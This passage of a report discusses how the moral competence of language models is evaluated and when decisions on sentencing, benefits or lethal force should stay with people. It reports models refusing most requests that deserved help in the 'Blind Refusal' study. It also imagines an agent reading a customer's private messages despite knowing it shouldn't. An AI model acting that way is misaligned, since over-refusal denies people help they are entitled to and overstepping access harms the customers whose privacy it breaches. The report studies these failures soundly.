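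Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on the new scenarios. Either their training didn't help with such cases, or the assessors couldn't recognise better answers. The assessors often disagreed. On average, about 73% of them chose the more popular answer in each pair.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, reached a more optimistic result with newer models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated the test with irrelevant details added to the cases, or with the cases placed after an emotional but unrelated story or an unrelated chat.

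The researchers used software to measure how similar in meaning each model's lists were, with 1 as the maximum score. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the distractions had not replaced the relevant features with others. A much weaker model did lose track of the relevant features, which suggests that the method can detect failure.

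However, a stable list can still be wrong, and a model that gave the same vague list for every case would score perfectly. An average can also hide one important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case. With distractions, nine still have a match that scores 0.85, but the tenth, the tenant's illness, disappears, and its closest match scores only 0.6. The average is still 0.825, well within the range the researchers observed.

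Both experiments used text. Lazar's group has labelled 190 first-person video clips for a similar test, but has no human scores to compare with the models' results. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge the war video described earlier, where the important fact might be visible for only a second.

### Why good answers do not settle the question

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives acceptable answers, but it is competent only if it gives them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. This matters to an organisation because a model that has only learned what good answers look like may fail on an unusual case.

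They identify three obstacles to testing competence. One is the "facsimile problem": a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they propose writing questions that are unlikely to be in that data. They also want researchers to vary the format, because some models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

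Another obstacle is that many considerations can bear on one case, and their importance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones affect the verdict. Most of the stability tests above vary only irrelevant details, so a model that ignored every detail could pass them.

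The remaining obstacle is that moral standards differ between cultures, but companies sell the same model worldwide. Haas and colleagues suggest that this may call for an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that AI models' moral answers are not pure imitation. They studied 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each of five moral themes, such as care and fairness, they compared each model's internal activity on scenarios about that theme with its activity on other scenarios. The resulting patterns also helped to distinguish Reddit posts that people had labelled with different themes. When the researchers artificially strengthened a pattern, the model's moral answers shifted predictably. The models therefore have internal representations of these themes that influence what they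 write, although a model can represent fairness and still apply it badly.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested models' moral abilities. All but one assessed verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard. Only 28 checked consistency, and three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict, so those reasons could mislead a reviewer, like the after-the-fact explanations described earlier.

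Snoswell and colleagues argue that matching a reference answer is the wrong goal for most moral questions, since reasonable people disagree about them. They would instead expect a model to stay within an acceptable range of verdicts, justify them adequately, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. An organisation could use the same standard for its human reviewers.

### Which supervised decisions are most exposed

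**Reading intent.** Moderators and fraud investigators often have to infer what someone meant. Models do fairly well on standard tests of this skill. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection, but did worse at recognising when someone had unknowingly said something hurtful. Fernandes and colleagues note that small changes in wording could alter models' answers in that study. In real cases, intent may depend on facts outside the text, such as an old quarrel between two users, and a human reviewer has an advantage only if they know those facts or can find them.

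*Blind Refusal* (2026), by Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, tested whether models would help people get round rules that didn't deserve compliance. Some rules were unjust or absurd, some came from a body with no authority, and others were reasonable but had a justified exception. Models gave useful help with 24.6% of 19,430 such requests, and with 22.7% of those involving a justified exception. They helped with 4.2% of the control requests, where refusing was appropriate. They refused 59.6% of the requests that deserved help and posed no separate safety concern.

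Lazar attributes this to the models' training rather than a lack of ability. But being more willing to help would not be enough by itself. In signal detection terms, the two rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a strong bias towards refusing. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the models would help with about 70% of the deserving requests, but also with 30% of the others. These figures combine very different models, as Lazar reports that OpenAI's refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved compliance, while Claude and Gemini distinguished the two cases better.

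This is a serious weakness in a system that handles benefit claims or account suspensions, where a rule may be sound in general but wrong for one person. Routing by confidence would miss these cases whenever the system was sure the rule applied, so the people affected need a way to ask for an exception themselves.

**Resolving conflicts of values.** *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning, points out that most tests check which values a model holds, and few check whether it can work out what those values require in practice. A model may rate both privacy and safety as important and still judge poorly whether a school should tell parents about a pupil's private message. Inconsistency is also most likely when values conflict, since omission bias in Lee and colleagues' test increased with disagreement among the philosophical roles.

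Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that training mainly on English text pulls models towards the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, and that this may persist when people use other languages. The tests have a similar bias, since almost all the theoretical frameworks in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues came from Western philosophy or psychology, and the 1,000-case test was only in English. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can judge an insult in Amharic. An English-speaking reviewer in another country may be no better, so human review helps only if the reviewer knows the community and its norms.

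### Who expects people to remain necessary

Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might. He and his colleagues want evidence of competence before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as allocating transplant organs. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that AI agents built on language models still lack the prerequisites for holding a coherent set of values. On this view, developers should test for those prerequisites before deciding which values a system should follow.

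Lazar is more optimistic. He considers the ability to reason well about a single written case "either solved or solvable", and suspects that nothing fundamental prevents models from being coherent across cases or acting on what they know. He also argues that relying on human review would sacrifice much of the benefit of AI agents, which face too many situations for people to check. Some automated system will therefore have to make moral judgements, even if its only job is to monitor another AI.

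But Lazar doesn't claim that current models are ready to work unsupervised. He says that nobody can trust an incoherent agent in situations unlike those it was trained on, and regards coherence as the main unsolved problem. He acknowledges that people are rarely coherent either, but that institutions and other people hold them to account. This is an argument for building similar checks around AI, and human supervision could be one of them.

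Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if moral competence requires responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. A higher test score wouldn't change that. For an organisation deciding where to assign reviewers, it is more useful to know whether its reviewers judge the same cases better than the system does. They may not, since the people supervising a discriminatory AI in the European experiment with hiring and lending professionals did not reliably correct it.

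An organisation could answer this question with tests on its own cases.

| Decision | Test | Result that would support less human review |
|---|---|---|
| Reading intent | Give the model and reviewers the same past cases in which the person's intent later became clear | The model recognises at least as many real threats and wrongly flags no more jokes |
| Making exceptions | Mix requests that deserve an exception with similar ones that don't | The model grants at least as many deserved exceptions as staff do, and no more undeserved ones |
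| Resolving conflicts of values | Repeat cases with the default reversed, or with the people's genders swapped | The model changes its verdict no more often than reviewers do, but does change it when a relevant fact changes |
| Applying local norms | Have a panel from each community judge a set of cases | The model's verdicts fall within the panel's range as often as a local reviewer's, in every community |

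The tests should use complete case files, because in a tidy summary someone has already picked out the relevant facts for the model. The tests don't need very many cases. If a model reversed its verdict in 2% of 400 repeated cases, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Reviewers would have to judge the two versions of a case weeks apart, because otherwise they might remember their first answer.

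Good answers on a test also don't guarantee good conduct in use. Snoswell and colleagues say that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. An AI agent might explain correctly why it shouldn't read a customer's private messages, then read them while trying to finish a task. An organisation that plans to let an agent act alone therefore needs to test how the agent behaves during realistic work.

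## Reasons to keep a decision with people even when AI is accurate

Many people would object to letting an AI system send someone to prison or choose whom to kill, even if it passed such tests and made fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. They may object partly because they doubt the tests, and more evidence could settle that doubt. But philosophers and lawyers also raise objections that would apply even if nobody doubted the system's accuracy.

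A decision can be accurate only if there is a right answer. A head scan either shows a bleed or it doesn't, but two sensible judges can give different sentences for the same burglary without either being wrong. Several of the objections to letting AI decide are much stronger for sentencing than for reading scans.

### Responsibility gaps

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that it is fair to blame people only for what they could have foreseen or controlled. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't always foresee or control what it does, so when it causes harm, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

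Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons because there may be no one to hold responsible when they kill unlawfully. Such a weapon might deliberately bomb soldiers who have surrendered. A pilot who did this would be tried for war crimes. Blaming the designers seems unfair if they built the weapon to choose its own targets and warned the army that it might choose badly. The commander ordered the mission but couldn't control the choice, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow's argument rests on the premise that it is wrong to fight a war by means that leave no one responsible for such killings.

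The argument applies even if the weapon commits fewer such crimes than soldiers do, because the families of the dead would still have nobody to put on trial. The prospect of blame also gives people more reason to take care over a decision.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think he overlooked a candidate. A person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does, which they call a "blank check". This would give a general a strong motive to insist on thorough testing. It is less clear that blaming the general would be fair, because a general imprisoned for an attack nobody could have foreseen would seem to be punished for having agreed to take responsibility rather than for committing a crime.

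*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that there is no responsibility gap, because Sparrow's picture of the weapon is incoherent. If the weapon makes genuine decisions, it should bear responsibility for them; otherwise responsibility stays with the people who designed and used it, even if it is hard to divide among them.

For most systems in use today, the responsibility gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. A hospital that knows its software misses 4% of bleeds is responsible for accepting that rate, even though it can't foresee which bleeds the software will miss. The law can also make a company pay compensation without proof of fault, as it does for many defective products, and require it to explain what went wrong. There may still be no one to punish, but that can also happen without a machine, as when a surgeon makes a blameless mistake.

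### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent such gaps through design. They borrow from the philosophy of free will, where some writers hold that people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. From this they derive two conditions that any autonomous system must meet to remain under meaningful human control:

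- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation.

A car that brakes by itself in an emergency could meet both conditions without anyone approving each stop, if it brakes for a child but not for a plastic bag and someone who understands its limits is accountable for how it works. The hiring manager who approved 180 rejections with one click is in the loop, yet her employer may meet neither condition. The software might mark applicants down for career breaks that the employer doesn't care about. Her name is on the rejections, but she doesn't know what the score measures, so tracing them to her would be a formality.

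The account therefore separates control from being in the loop, which makes it useful for systems too fast for anyone to supervise case by case. It is less helpful for deciding whose reasons count as moral. A government could build a surveillance system that responds exactly to its officials' aims, with every arrest traceable to a named minister, and still use it to jail people for criticising the government.

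### A right to a human decision

Someone facing a grave decision may deserve a hearing from another person as well as the right result. Suppose a family court is about to take a mother's child into care on the recommendation of software that is right 99% of the time. The software can be that accurate without anyone having listened to her, understood what the loss would mean or given her reasons she can dispute. On this view, a hearing has value even if it doesn't change the outcome, because it treats her as someone to reason with. EU and UK law already entitle some people to human review, and this argument would support such a right even if the reviews never corrected an error.

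In the 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for a general right of this kind: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about each individual, and harm to third parties. He found each inadequate and argued instead for a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains. In the Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq describes this as a claim to be treated by "a well-calibrated instrument" more than a claim to a correct decision.

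Huq points out that individual appeals to people can add errors as well as remove them. He imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. Suppose software grades 1,000 pupils and gets 40 grades wrong. The parents of 100 pupils appeal, but only five of those grades are too low. If the reviewers raise all five but also give in to 15 parents whose children's grades were correct, 50 grades end up wrong, and the new errors favour families who knew how to complain. Huq would therefore direct review at the tool's overall performance and how to improve it, as well as at single cases.

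A human decision doesn't guarantee a hearing either. The Cigna doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a claim. But Huq's alternative relies on calibration, which is a property of many decisions taken together, so the mother can't learn from it whether the court has understood her case. A system can also pass an overall check while doing badly for a small group. A court or agency could adopt his proposal to protect people who never appeal, and also offer hearings to protect those with something to say that isn't in the file. It would need to audit the changes people make after hearings as carefully as it audits the software.

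### Discretion and mercy

One argument for keeping a decision with people is that someone must have the power to depart from a rule, because no rule can list every justified exception in advance. Suppose a benefits office stops payments after three missed appointments, and a claimant missed the third because her daughter had died that week. Even if the rule is a good one and software applies it perfectly, a decent official would make an exception.

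*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a legal right based on part of this idea. Whether a rule respects the right depends on how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. A court that detains someone because of a statistical pattern needs far more justification than a shop that wrongly refuses someone a discount. A well-designed system could meet these requirements itself, for example by asking for more information when the stakes are high and the person is unusual.

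Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more doubtful, arguing that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and perhaps never will be. They also warn that automation favours facts that are easy to quantify, which can change the nature of the decision. For example, software can count missed appointments much more easily than it can assess grief. But some of this argument concerns AI's ability, which can improve. Current models tend not to make justified exceptions, but that would not be a reason to keep people on the task if a later model recognised such exceptions better than caseworkers do.

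Mercy is harder to automate than making exceptions because it doesn't correct a poor fit between a rule and a case. An official who makes an exception thinks the rule fits the case badly, but a judge who lets a dying man go home early may think he deserves his full sentence. Releasing him would not be the right answer on any measure of accuracy. It may also matter who shows mercy, since it means giving up a punishment one has the authority to impose, and it is doubtful that software has that authority.

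The main objection to discretion is that officials don't use it evenly. They may show more sympathy to people who speak well, look remorseful or remind them of their own children. Writing the grounds for leniency into a rule would be fairer to everyone else, but the rule would miss any ground that nobody thought of. A compromise is to let officials depart from the rule if they record their reasons each time, so that auditors can look for favouritism and lawmakers can amend a rule that often needs exceptions.

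### Who may settle disputed values

The earlier head-scan example treated a missed bleed as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Public decisions involve similar trade-offs. Bail decisions, for example, depend on how many harmless people a court may lock up to prevent one assault, even if nobody writes the number down. That number can't be determined from data, and reasonable people disagree about it. Whoever sets it for everybody needs the authority to do so, which in a democracy comes from election or lawful appointment, and from the public's power to object and replace them.

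This objection applies even to an accurate system, because accuracy is measured against labels and thresholds that already reflect someone's judgment. An engineer at a private company could decide a public question by choosing a threshold, without voters or even the agency noticing.

But officials could make that choice openly and leave its application to software, much as parliaments set tax rates and computers work out the bills. Voters don't choose caseworkers either, and a thousand caseworkers applying their private values may have less legitimacy than one published threshold that a legislature has debated. This works only if lawmakers can state the values before the cases arise. When lawmakers have a jury decide what was "reasonable", they deliberately leave part of the value judgement to the jurors.

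### The moral crumple zone

All these arguments assume that the person actually makes the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes what can happen otherwise. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

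A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits the description fairly well. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her the kind of job that Bainbridge warned about, watching for a rare event while a machine did the work. The federal investigation also criticised the company's safety culture.

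This is a serious problem for the responsibility argument in particular. If nobody can fairly be blamed for a machine's error, adding someone who decides in name only puts the blame on a person who doesn't deserve it. Green made a related objection to laws that require human oversight of government algorithms.

Keeping a person in charge can also lead to more deaths. Suppose that, in every 100,000 emergency calls, ranking software makes 20 fatal mistakes and experienced dispatchers make 30. A city with 100,000 calls a year that leaves the ranking to dispatchers accepts about ten extra deaths a year. Nobody will know which ten people the software would have saved, so their families can't complain, whereas the family of someone killed by a software mistake will want to know why no person was involved. Even so, it is hard to see how the value of having someone to blame could outweigh those ten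 deaths. The same reasoning might even support a duty to automate.

### Whether people want a human decider

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They tended to think a machine can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice was one of the more promising ways to make it acceptable.

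Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans about human and AI judges in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), and found that people considered the human judge fairer. But the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand, and under some conditions an AI judge seemed no less fair than a human one. People also seemed to favor human judges more because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough than because they felt that only a person can hear someone out. If so, the public's preference supports the dignity argument less than it first appears to.

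In a Dutch survey experiment, Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that people worried about automated decisions in general, but often rated specific decisions by AI at least as highly as those by human experts. The Regulatory Review also suggests that demand for human decisions may in time give way to demand for AI decisions. All these studies used imagined cases. Someone who has just lost custody of a child might feel differently from a survey participant, and AI has changed a great deal since most participants answered.

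People's preference for a human decision is still a reason to offer them that choice where it is easy to provide. It is a weaker reason to require a human decision for everyone, especially if the people affected by the extra errors are not the ones expressing the preference.

### Which arguments require a person in each case

| Argument | Does it require a person in each case? | What would satisfy it |
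|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Usually not | Someone who understands the system's error rate, chose to accept it and has to answer for it |
| Meaningful human control | No | A system that responds to the right reasons, and a person to whom others can trace its outcomes |
| Being heard | Yes, if the stakes are grave and the person wants a hearing | Someone who listens and can change the result |
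| Exceptions | Only if people recognise them better than the system does | A way to ask for an exception, and a reliable means of judging the request |
| Mercy | Yes | Someone with the authority to give up the punishment |
| Legitimacy | Only if the law leaves a value judgement to each case | Accountable officials who set and publish the standard |

Few rows of the table apply to a hospital's scan-reading software, beyond the need for the hospital to be accountable for its choice of product. The scan has a right answer, the decision doesn't involve mercy, and most patients care more about having a bleed found than about having a person look for it. Nearly every row applies to decisions about a person's liberty or life.

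### Sentencing

A criminal sentence has several purposes, and predicting crime helps with only one of them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received scores predicting reoffending. Youth raised the score because young offenders tend to reoffend more, but judges continued to show them leniency, in line with a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count many of these sentences as errors, although the judges were pursuing a different aim.

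US courts have protected some human discretion in sentencing. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences, partly because they left no room to consider "the diverse frailties of humankind". In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to see a commercial risk score, but not to use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long.

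Human judgement is harder to defend in bail decisions because they depend much more on prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used New York City records to simulate an algorithm that decided whom to jail before trial. They estimated that it could jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Stevenson and Doleac's finding is a reason to be cautious about such estimates, since judges may have had other aims here too. But if the true figure were even a quarter as large, leaving the prediction to judges would keep many people in jail for no benefit.

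The arguments therefore support having a judge decide the sentence, with enough time to hear the defendant and the power to show mercy. They give much less support to having the judge estimate the risk unaided. A court could take the estimate from software, and the judge could decide how much weight to give it.

### Lethal force and the UN talks

Sparrow has also argued that war requires some respect for the enemy, even while killing them, and that sending an autonomous weapon fails to show it. If he is right, someone must consider each human target, however accurate the weapon is. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that the distinction between these weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. A soldier who fires artillery at a distant hillside doesn't consider the individuals on it either. This reply shows that armies already don't meet Sparrow's standard, but a critic could see that as a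 reason to restrict artillery instead of permitting autonomous weapons.

If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, an army would also have to justify using soldiers instead. This is the best argument for autonomous weapons, but it depends on battlefield evidence that outsiders can seldom check. The argument for a human decision is also much weaker when the target is an object. A ship's defences may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a missile, unlike a person, is not owed respect or a hearing. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in 2021, when it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and regulating the rest.

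In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address given on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that some decisions must never be delegated, and that those concerning human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He warned that someone on a list of suspects may be reduced to a piece of data, and that giving AI systems legal personality could leave the people they harm facing a faceless entity. He didn't specify whether "control" means approving each decision or governing the system as a whole, but he did urge governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at their meeting in Geneva in November.

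Countries did not agree on legally binding rules for "killer robots". About 100 wanted them, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the meeting, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

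ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the meeting ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether any new rules would be binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. Some observers and former officers now think states should consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Activists who want a treaty say that armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.
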